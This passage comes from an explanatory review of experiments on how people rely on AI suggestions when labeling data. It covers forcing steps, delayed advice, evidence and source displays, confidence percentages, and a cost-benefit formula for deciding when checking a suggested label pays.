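Over-reliance on the wrong ingredient fell by 16 points (p = 0.003). The drop for the whole choice was small and could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people who had no AI.

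Overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those meals should have added almost five points to the share of right ingredients across all meals, but that share rose by only one point. This rough calculation suggests that people with a forcing step did worse when the AI was right.

In one condition without forcing, which resembles a labeling screen, participants also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure of its suggestion. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation, so a low percentage apparently wasn't enough to make people examine the meal more carefully.

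People who trusted and liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, though this is only a correlation. Users found the versions with a forcing step, which protected them from the AI's errors, significantly more complex. Their average rating for "I would like to use this system frequently" was also lower with these versions, but the drop from 3.78 to 3.62 out of 5 was not significant.

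Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. Over-reliance on the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoyed thinking more. It fell from 50% to 37% among the others, which was not a significant change. Both groups found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), but only those who enjoyed thinking more improved significantly on the whole choice.

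The benefit was therefore larger for people who enjoy thinking, though only slightly on the easier part of the task. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half of the participants separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two effects differ. Liking for the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 among the people who gained more, but didn't fall among the others.

### Changing when the advice appears

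Later experiments found similar trade-offs. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model. The model was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it only 27% of the time. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate on pairs the AI got right (p = 0.049). They were somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, but this difference was not significant. When people asked, they were more likely to follow the advice, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

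The second experiment tested the model's percentage score for how similar two faces were. Its 77 participants always saw the verdict, but on half of the pairs they saw the score only if they asked for it. They asked 13% of the time, and in these cases they followed the verdict less often, including when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict, and the score did not settle their doubt.

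In the third experiment, 86 people either saw the verdict together with the faces or answered first and saw it only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer.

| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict they had seen | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer without seeing it | – | 1.9% |
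| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance at the cost of more under-reliance. Their first experiment fits this conclusion, but the results of the third are more complicated. Fewer people rejected right verdicts, and fewer accepted the wrong verdicts they were shown. But when a person's first answer matched the AI's mistake, no verdict appeared, so nothing prompted them to check their answer again. Counting these cases, people ended with the AI's wrong answer in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw every verdict.

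Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing advice in any of the three experiments. A labeling screen that interrupts the reviewer only when she disagrees with the suggestion would have the same gap as the third experiment, because it would not interrupt her to check the Danube label if she also thought that Prague was on the Danube.

### Giving people part of the answer

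Another way to prompt thinking is to explain an AI's suggestion only partly, leaving people to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar mistakes. An AI suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

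This is a problem for the idea that people check more if they have to fill in the gaps themselves. In tasks like these, a full explanation may contain what a person needs to verify the answer, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiment, so withholding part of it can make verification harder. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, though here the benefit came from explanations in general.

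In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested forcing steps on work closer to data labeling. They asked 34 IBM employees to edit an AI's draft replies to questions about company policy, using a reference document. Each person completed eight tasks, four of which had drafts containing false text. Half the tasks included a forcing step. Depending on their group, participants had to write their own reply before seeing the draft, had to read the document first, or saw highlights on the passages most similar to the draft.

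On a checklist of six questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness, replies averaged 5.8 when the draft was sound and 4.3 when it was false. None of the forcing steps significantly reduced this gap. The paper's introduction claims that the steps improved quality overall, but that result was not significant either (p = 0.079). The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit.

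Writing a reply first didn't always stop people from using a false draft. One user wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the false draft and submitted a reworded version of it. Others combined the false draft with their own reply. One false draft allowed an employee to pay for a private hotel stay with the company credit card. A user kept that sentence and added the correct rule, which was to use a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. This mistake isn't possible when someone only chooses between two labels, but it is when they also write a correction or a reason for the label.

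The false drafts may not explain the whole drop in quality. They always came with the same four questions, which may have been harder to answer. The participants also resisted them fairly well, using the AI's text in 13% of replies when it was false and in 92% when it was sound.

### What makes people check less

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues tested three features of the task. Participants reviewed ten figures, but only the last seven counted toward the results. Four of those seven were wrong.

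Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, than people who only had to click "incorrect". Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and there was no difference in a statistical model that included other factors. The extra work made people rely on the AI more but didn't clearly make their decisions worse. A team that wants to catch as many wrong labels as possible should still avoid making rejection harder than acceptance. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

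People whose first three suggested figures were wrong were about as accurate on the next seven as people whose first three were right. They may have judged each figure separately. Those who began with wrong figures may also have missed the errors, since nobody told them whether their answers were right, and so had no reason to become suspicious.

Pay had no clear effect either. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. This was a weaker incentive than the maze experiment's bonus for each right answer, because the prize was small and most participants wouldn't win it. Beck and colleagues add that the task may have been too hard for more effort to help.

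Expectations seem to matter more. In another part of the clinical-notes study, participants highlighted a term and the system offered ten possible codes for it from a medical vocabulary of over 400,000. If none fitted, they could search for a better one. The system recorded whether they searched, which is more direct evidence of checking than most experiments have.

Clinicians searched further 17% of the time when the right code was in the list, and more than 80% of the time when it was missing because the term was difficult for the system. They evidently had a good sense of when the list would lack the right code. For seven of the clinicians, Levy and colleagues also removed the right code from the list for some terms that the system normally handled well. These clinicians searched further in 73% of such cases and found both the term and its right code for only 53% of them on average, compared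 with 76% in the other groups.

They often settled for a related code or decided that none existed. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned that labels above 80% are usually right is least likely to look further at those labels.

### What an item can reveal that a vote can't

According to premise 4, the item and the evidence for its label contain information that the percentage doesn't. A vote of four to one doesn't show what the dissenter noticed, such as the word "Prague". Reading an item can also show that the instructions don't cover it, or that the labelers seem to have judged only part of it.

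In the face-matching experiment, people had information that the AI had not used correctly. Those who answered before seeing the AI's verdict were right on 74% of the pairs that it got wrong. When the verdict contradicted them, they kept 84% of their right answers and gave up 59% of their wrong ones. The faces clearly helped them tell right advice from wrong. But their first answers were right only about 88% of the time overall, so they would have been less accurate ignoring the AI than following it.

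The odds from the section on votes show how much a check should count. Suppose that labels with a 4–1 vote are right 90% of the time, as in the earlier mixed dataset. The odds that such a label is right are 9 to 1. If a reviewer reads the item and judges the label wrong, the odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of right labels she judges wrong) / (share of wrong labels she judges wrong)

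In the face-matching experiment, people's first answers contradicted 11% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. If a reviewer who rejects right and wrong labels at those rates thinks a label is wrong, the odds that it is right fall to about 1.3 to 1, so it still has a 57% chance of being right. If looking at a map lets her reject 95% of wrong labels and only 1% of right ones, the chance that a label she rejects is right falls to 9%. If she rejects right and wrong labels equally often, her reading doesn't change the odds.

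This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the labelers' mistakes. On misleading items they probably are related, because she is likely to share the belief that misled the labelers. A reviewer who stops after the second step has in effect cast a sixth vote. The third step can catch a mistake they share, because the map doesn't depend on what she and the labelers believe.

Some reviewers also lack the skill to use the information they are given. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of errors that took a figure from the wrong year or category. They could find both kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. When finding an error required understanding the rules for which figures count, they caught only 31%, although every screen showed a summary of the rules.

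In one case, the suggested figure was right, but reviewers could only recognize this if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of them judged it correctly. On these conceptual questions, reviewers rejected a right figure more often than wrong ones. The tables held the necessary information, so premise 4 was in a sense true of these reviewers, but they would have done better to accept the suggestions.

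### Careful people and effective prompts

People who seem more careful often make better decisions, but this doesn't show that prompting others to be careful would help. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those with a less favorable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

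Skepticism may have made these people check. But they may also have been better at reading tables, or more inclined to click "incorrect" in a task where four of the seven suggestions were wrong. In a project where nine labels in ten are right, the same inclination could lower accuracy. A manager who tells reviewers to distrust the AI may make them reject more labels without making them better at judging which ones are wrong.

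Need for cognition raises the same problem. Among the people who had AI advice in the meal task, those who enjoyed thinking more got the whole choice right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. The study did not assign this trait, which may go along with education, experience or interest in the task. A similar comparison in the IBM experiment has the added problem of being partly circular. Users who over-relied on the AI scored lower on quality, but they lost points on the checklist for including the same false text that led Ashktorab and colleagues to classify them as over-reliant.

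Random assignment avoids these problems but supports a narrower claim. In the meal task, forcing steps led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong ingredients, and partial explanations led fewer people to follow wrong suggestions about paths and grammar. Neither the forcing steps nor the timing changes in the face-matching experiments significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately.

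However, these experiments assigned prompts, and most did not record whether people then checked anything. During a 30-second wait, someone might examine the meal or look at another window. So when a prompt fails, either people checked and couldn't find the error, or they never looked. In the first case, they need more skill or better evidence, and a stricter prompt would only slow them down.

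## Evidence shown in place of verdicts and percentages

A reviewer who pauses over the Danube sentence may still not know which river runs through Prague. A labeling screen could show her a map or a line from an encyclopedia and leave out the suggested label and the percentage, so that she has to decide from the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared screens like this with screens that show an AI's verdict (its suggested label) and a percentage. The researchers, working at Google DeepMind, were looking for ways to keep human supervision of AI reliable as AI output gets harder to check.

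### A confidence score that counts runs

Participants judged whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority label counted as correct.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with access to a search engine. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, selected quotes, explained what they meant for each claim, and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left about 33 runs on average. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, with this "confidence":

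confidence = (valid runs that gave the most common verdict) / (all valid runs)

If 20 of 33 valid runs rate a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 61%. The confidence is therefore an agreement percentage. It was fairly well calibrated, and participants were told in the instructions that they could read it as the likelihood that the AI's rating was correct.

The AI's verdict was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the study, online workers judged the same sentences without the AI's help, though they could search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time.

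The AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority label was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' majority label for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, significantly higher than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The 89.3% figure may be slightly optimistic, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off based on its results on these same sentences and did not test it on new ones.

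### Ten versions of one fact-check

In the second wave, ten groups judged the low-confidence sentences. One group worked alone, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was inaccurate. Everyone could still search the web, so even the group working alone could check the content, though it had to find the evidence itself.

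The table shows how often individual participants were right on the 280 sentences.

| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The paper also gives 69.3% for people working alone, in a caption, but 67.3% appears in its statistical results and fits the other figures in that row. The 45% is an estimate from the rest of its row.)

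Of the nine displays, only search results with quotes significantly improved overall accuracy compared with working alone (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Because all nine displays were compared with the same baseline, one result at this level is only moderate evidence.

The third row is the most informative because those participants saw the same quotes as the people in the second row, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict. These additions made them more accurate when the verdict was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out, so their overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of people working alone. Every display carried a warning that it could be misleading, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep wrong verdicts from misleading them.

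Search results without selected quotes made little difference (68.7%), although people spent longer on them than on any other display. A reviewer given a page of links about the Danube still has to do most of the checking herself, whereas a quote that places Prague on the Vltava nearly completes the check. This fits the maze experiment, where a highlighted path helped but written directions with the same information didn't.

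The debate didn't help either. Participants scored 64.9% with it, which was not significantly different from working alone. It had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped paying attention.

### Verdicts with and without a percentage

One group saw only the verdict and its confidence, like the reviewer who sees "accurate" with "80% chose this" beside it. When the verdict was wrong, these participants were right significantly less often than people working alone (p = 0.042). The effect size suggests they were right roughly 53% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. Participants who saw evidence without a verdict were more accurate overall than this group (p = 0.043).

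Another group saw the verdict without the confidence percentage, and its accuracy on the AI's errors did not fall significantly. The study reports no direct test of adding the percentage to the verdict, and the verdict may have had almost the same effect with or without it, so this result doesn't establish that the percentage caused the over-reliance. Evidence was not significantly better than the verdict alone. Over-reliance was, if anything, slightly smaller when the AI's full reasoning appeared with the percentage than without it.

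The study can't isolate the effect of an agreement percentage because the confidence figure never appeared on its own. When it appeared with the AI's reasoning but no verdict, accuracy on the AI's errors did not fall significantly. The percentages were also all low. For these 280 sentences, the screen would have shown something like "low (60%)", which should have made people cautious. People who saw the figure with a verdict still over-relied on the AI, which is consistent with the meal experiment, where a confidence figure for uncertain suggestions didn't improve people's choices. The study doesn't show how people would respond to a wrong label with 90% beside it.

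The study also varied what people saw but did not measure how hard they thought. Jain and colleagues compare the evidence display to cognitive forcing and write that it makes people engage analytically. People spent more time per sentence with the display than when working alone, but that may be because they had more to read.

The study also counts the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict is wrong, even if the evidence it shows is correct. An AI could quote a page that places Prague on the Vltava and still call the Danube sentence accurate. Someone who saw only the quote would probably get the right answer, and the study would count this as resisting a wrong AI. The 64.0% in the table may therefore combine cases where good quotes helped people with cases where bad quotes misled them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest scoring each piece of information separately.

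### Bonuses and practice

In another comparison, participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among people working alone, the bonus raised accuracy on the AI's errors from about 61% to 67% (p = 0.049) but did not significantly raise overall accuracy. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on it even with the bonus. This is a problem for the cost-benefit explanation, since a bonus had reduced over-reliance in the mazes, possibly because an error in written reasoning is harder to spot, even for someone who is trying, than a suggested path that visibly crosses a wall.

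With a bonus, people who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for people working alone, and the difference was no longer significant.

To get enough judgments for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition and opened it to everyone in their pool, including people who had already done the task. When these people handled the low-confidence sentences and the AI handled the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% earlier with unassisted people. The two-point gain can't all be credited to the evidence, because the participants were also more experienced.

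A third wave was a fairer comparison because both the assisted and unassisted conditions were open to the whole pool. Unassisted participants were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the less practised group had achieved with evidence. Adding evidence made no significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

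| Who judged the low-confidence sentences in the third wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority of people working alone | 90.3% |
| Majority of people with search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Majority of people with the fullest display | 88.9% |

Some of these participants took part in more than one condition, so people working alone may have learned from displays they had seen earlier. Even so, a team with experienced reviewers has little reason to expect much from an evidence display like this one, and more reason to avoid showing those reviewers the AI's whole output.

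### Sources and explanations beside an answer

Many AI tools show their answer with links to sources, so the user sees both a verdict and a way to check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called "Theta" always gave an answer, sometimes with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The researchers had prepared its responses so that half of the answers were wrong, without telling participants.

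| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers.)

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so most of the questions were like the sentence about Reno and Los Angeles. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

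The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people agreed at the same rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would be right about 65% of the time with sources alone and 69% with sources and an explanation. They would be right 80% of the time if they accepted every answer.

Kim and colleagues also measured checking directly by recording whether people opened the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. People opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that came with sources, and those who did took about twice as long. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't and 19.5% when no sources were available.

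People chose whether to click the links, so those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious. They still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and generally accurate. To use the evidence behind a link, a reader has to open the page, find the relevant sentence and notice that it contradicts the answer.

In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then opened the sources and found the mistake. People in this study opened sources in 64% of cases, far more often than in the online experiment, perhaps because a researcher was watching. Some also became more confident when ChatGPT repeated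 the same answer, which is the simplest version of an agreement percentage based on repeated runs.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Explanations sometimes help people catch an error. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Brazil's share is roughly half, so a reader could reject the answer without opening a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

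Most people accepted the answer even when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment also can't show whether contradictions would make people reject right answers.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests that sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But the review found that nearly all the experiments it covered measured reliance, and few measured whether people checked the answers. When people rely less on wrong answers, researchers often infer that they checked them, but the same result could occur if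 the display merely made people suspicious.

### Retrieved passages and explanations in 2023

An older experiment compared evidence with explanations more directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be misleading. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims after reading ten passages from Wikipedia. Four groups of participants saw either those passages without a verdict, ChatGPT's explanation and verdict, both, or neither. A fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

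| Shown with the claim | Participants right when ChatGPT was right | Participants right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, explanation and verdict | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Passages and explanations produced almost the same overall accuracy, 73% and 74%, but people made different mistakes. People given an explanation did well when ChatGPT was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. Those given passages were less accurate when ChatGPT was right but avoided most of the harm when it was wrong. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 54% with passages alone and 43% with both, so adding the explanation seemed to bring back some of that harm, much as the AI's reasoning did in the DeepMind experiment.

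People also took much longer with passages, at 2.53 minutes per claim compared with 1.01 with explanations. At those rates, a person would judge about 17 claims correctly in an hour with passages and 44 with explanations. A team with a fixed number of paid hours might therefore prefer explanations, provided it can tolerate the errors people copy from the AI.

Current models are much better than GPT-3.5, so the 78% is a poor guide to today's AI fact-checkers. The human results may be less outdated, but each condition had only 16 people. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, also found that wrong LLM labels misled people who judged whether statements were true. Their participants reported less confidence when they made these mistakes, which suggests some had doubts but followed the label anyway.

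### How far the evidence supports checking

The DeepMind experiment gives the best support for premise 4, that the item and its evidence hold information that the percentage lacks. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people who saw the quotes it had found, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Some of their advantage came from their own knowledge and searches, since people working alone also beat the AI. But seeing the quotes raised accuracy six points above that of people working alone, so the quotes contained useful information that the AI's vote had not captured.

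But this information rarely exposed the AI's mistakes. On sentences the AI got wrong, quotes raised accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with working alone, and in the work by Si and colleagues, passages raised it by five points. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The gains were larger on items the AI got right, where evidence helped people reach the label the AI would have suggested. On items it got wrong, showing evidence helped mainly because people didn't see a misleading verdict.

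Kim and colleagues found a larger effect: sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points. Their sources were generally accurate and relevant, whereas the Wikipedia passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for almost a fifth of the claims. The quality of the evidence probably matters a great deal. For example, a reviewer can catch the Danube error with a good map but might miss it with a travel article about "the great Danube cities".

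Premise 5, that checking gives better labels with acceptable effort, holds for some items and fails for others. On the 280 sentences, people who checked using quotes were almost 13 percentage points more accurate than they would have been by accepting every verdict. Across all 1,918, people working alone were right 75.1% of the time and practised people 82.7%, both below the AI's 87.7%. In the 2023 experiment, accepting all of ChatGPT's verdicts would have given 78% accuracy, more than people achieved with passages or explanations. In these experiments, checking improved on the AI's label only where the AI's runs disagreed, and checking took longer.

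Sending only low-confidence sentences to people also leaves many errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy figures imply that about 111 of its wrong labels were among the 280 low-confidence sentences and about 125 among the other 1,638. More than half of its mistakes therefore had a confidence above 62%, and no reviewer would have seen them. Checking those 1,638 sentences would raise accuracy only if people corrected more of the 125 wrong labels than they made wrong among the roughly 1,513 right ones.

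## When following the percentage is the better choice

Checking takes time and can turn a right label into a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer spends hours checking 1,000 suggested labels, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. She corrects 30 of the wrong ones but overturns 5% of the right ones, or about 48. The dataset now has 932 correct labels instead of 950. This is the most serious objection to premise 5, and it doesn't depend on her being careless, since she caught most of the errors and left 95% of the right labels alone.

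### What a check is worth

Five quantities decide whether a check pays:

- **q** is the chance that the suggested label is right, given its percentage.
- **c** is the chance that the checker corrects the label if it is wrong.
- **f** is the chance that she overturns the label if it is right.
- **L** is the cost of a wrong label in the dataset.
- **k** is the cost of a check, mostly the reviewer's time.

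A check removes an error with probability (1 − q)c and creates one with probability qf. Checking therefore pays when

L × ((1 − q)c − qf) > k

The part inside the large brackets is the change in accuracy. With c = 0.6 and f = 0.05, as in the opening example, 100 checks have these effects on average:

| q | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels overturned | Change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
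| 62% | 22.8 | 3.1 | +19.7 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 4.0 | +8.0 |
| 92% | 4.8 | 4.6 | +0.2 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 5.0 | −4.4 |

In the last two rows, checking would do harm even if it took no time or effort. Such checks break even at q = c/(c + f), about 0.92 here, which depends only on the ratio of c to f. At q = 0.95, right labels outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so for checking to help, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. In this example she is 12 times as likely. With the map from the Danube case, she can reject 95% of wrong labels and 1% of right ones, so the ratio is 95 and the break-even point rises to about 0.99. The objection therefore applies only to weak checks of labels that are very likely to be right.

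Counting the time a check takes lowers the break-even to (c − k/L)/(c + f). If avoiding a wrong label is worth the time of ten checks, the break-even falls from 92% to 77%. Even the reviewer with the map, working on labels that are right 95% of the time, needs about 26 checks to add one correct label, so checking is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong label is worth more than the time those checks take. A wrong label may do great harm in a patient's record but almost none among millions of training items. Accuracy per unit of time, the measure in one of the IBM experiments, does not account for L.

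The formula assumes a single level of checking, but a reviewer can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a light check as catching the obvious errors and a deeper one as requiring recalculation, outside sources or an expert. In one of its examples, raising the chance of catching an error by a given small amount takes twice as much effort at the most thorough level as at the lightest. A quick look at a high-percentage label can therefore be worthwhile when a full check isn't, provided the reviewer doesn't overturn labels on a vague suspicion.

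Three earlier experiments give rough values of c and f: the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, and the third face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues.

| Task | AI's label right | c | f | Break-even q | Change from accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, with AI advice | 75% | 39% | 28% | 58% | −11 points |
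| Low-confidence sentences, people working alone | 60.5% | 62% | 29% | 68% | +7 points |
| The same sentences, with quotes | 60.5% | 64% | 21% | 76% | +13 points |
| Face matching, answering first | 92.5% | 63% | 4% | 94% | +0.7 points |

The car buyers were only slightly more likely to reject a wrong verdict than a right one, so their judgment would have helped only if the AI had been right less than 58% of the time. The people who matched faces and the people who checked sentences caught similar shares of errors, but the face matchers overturned far fewer correct labels.

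These values are specific to particular people and items, and they probably also change with the percentage. Wrong labels with high agreement tend to be on items that would mislead the checker too, so c is likely to be lower for them. Right labels with high agreement tend to be on easy items, so f is also likely to be lower. A team would have to measure both at each level of agreement, for example with items whose labels it already knows.

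### When the percentage overstates q

The calculation needs q, and the percentage on the screen is often a poor substitute. In the earlier example of five labelers who sometimes copied the same source, a 5–0 vote was right only 82% of the time. A manager who reads "100%" as q will expect checking to only introduce errors, losing 5 correct labels per 100 checks. With the real q of 82%, the same checks would add about 7 correct labels. Because the percentage is overstated, she skips the items that most need checking.

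A percentage can also understate q. In the earlier panel of a hundred labelers, a 70–30 majority was almost certainly right. A manager who assumes q is 0.7 will expect to gain about 14 correct labels per 100 checks but will instead lose about 5.

Checking too few labels is a harder mistake to discover than checking too many. Reviewers who check too many leave a record of how often they confirmed the labels, which can show that q was higher than it seemed. If nobody checks the labels marked 100%, the team has no such record and can't tell whether its rule is "ecologically rational", in Gigerenzer's term.

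### Do people and AI do better together?

If people were generally good at choosing when to overrule an AI, the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The results below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine tasks with different scales.

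| Performance of people and AI together | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

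People did better on average with AI help than without it, but when the AI was more accurate than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Labeling belongs in the third row because a labeler chooses from a fixed set of options.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since q was the same in both tasks, the difference must have come from c and f.

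Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, but the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one project. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from an AI. The findings therefore aren't evidence against sending some items to people and leaving the rest to the AI.

Narrower reviews show the same pattern. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people with AI advice were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies it covers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when an AI is more accurate than people, they can improve their accuracy simply by always following it. That raises the question of why a person should be involved, unless ethics or the law requires it.

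Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the meta-analysis is too pessimistic about what people could achieve. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed its 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

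With such feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did worse (g = −0.17). The estimated difference was 0.34 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps people learn from feedback which explanations to believe.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is tentative, because none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, and those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. But reviewers in data labeling usually never learn which of their decisions were wrong, and without that feedback they have little chance of improving their c and f.

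### A sound decision with a bad result

Suppose labels marked 95% are right 95% of the time. If a reviewer accepts one without examining it and it turns out to be wrong, she has over-relied by the usual definition.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance and object that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. It can also lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications, and an AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as "appropriate" in the first case and "over-reliance" in the second.

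They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, and doing so is appropriate even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

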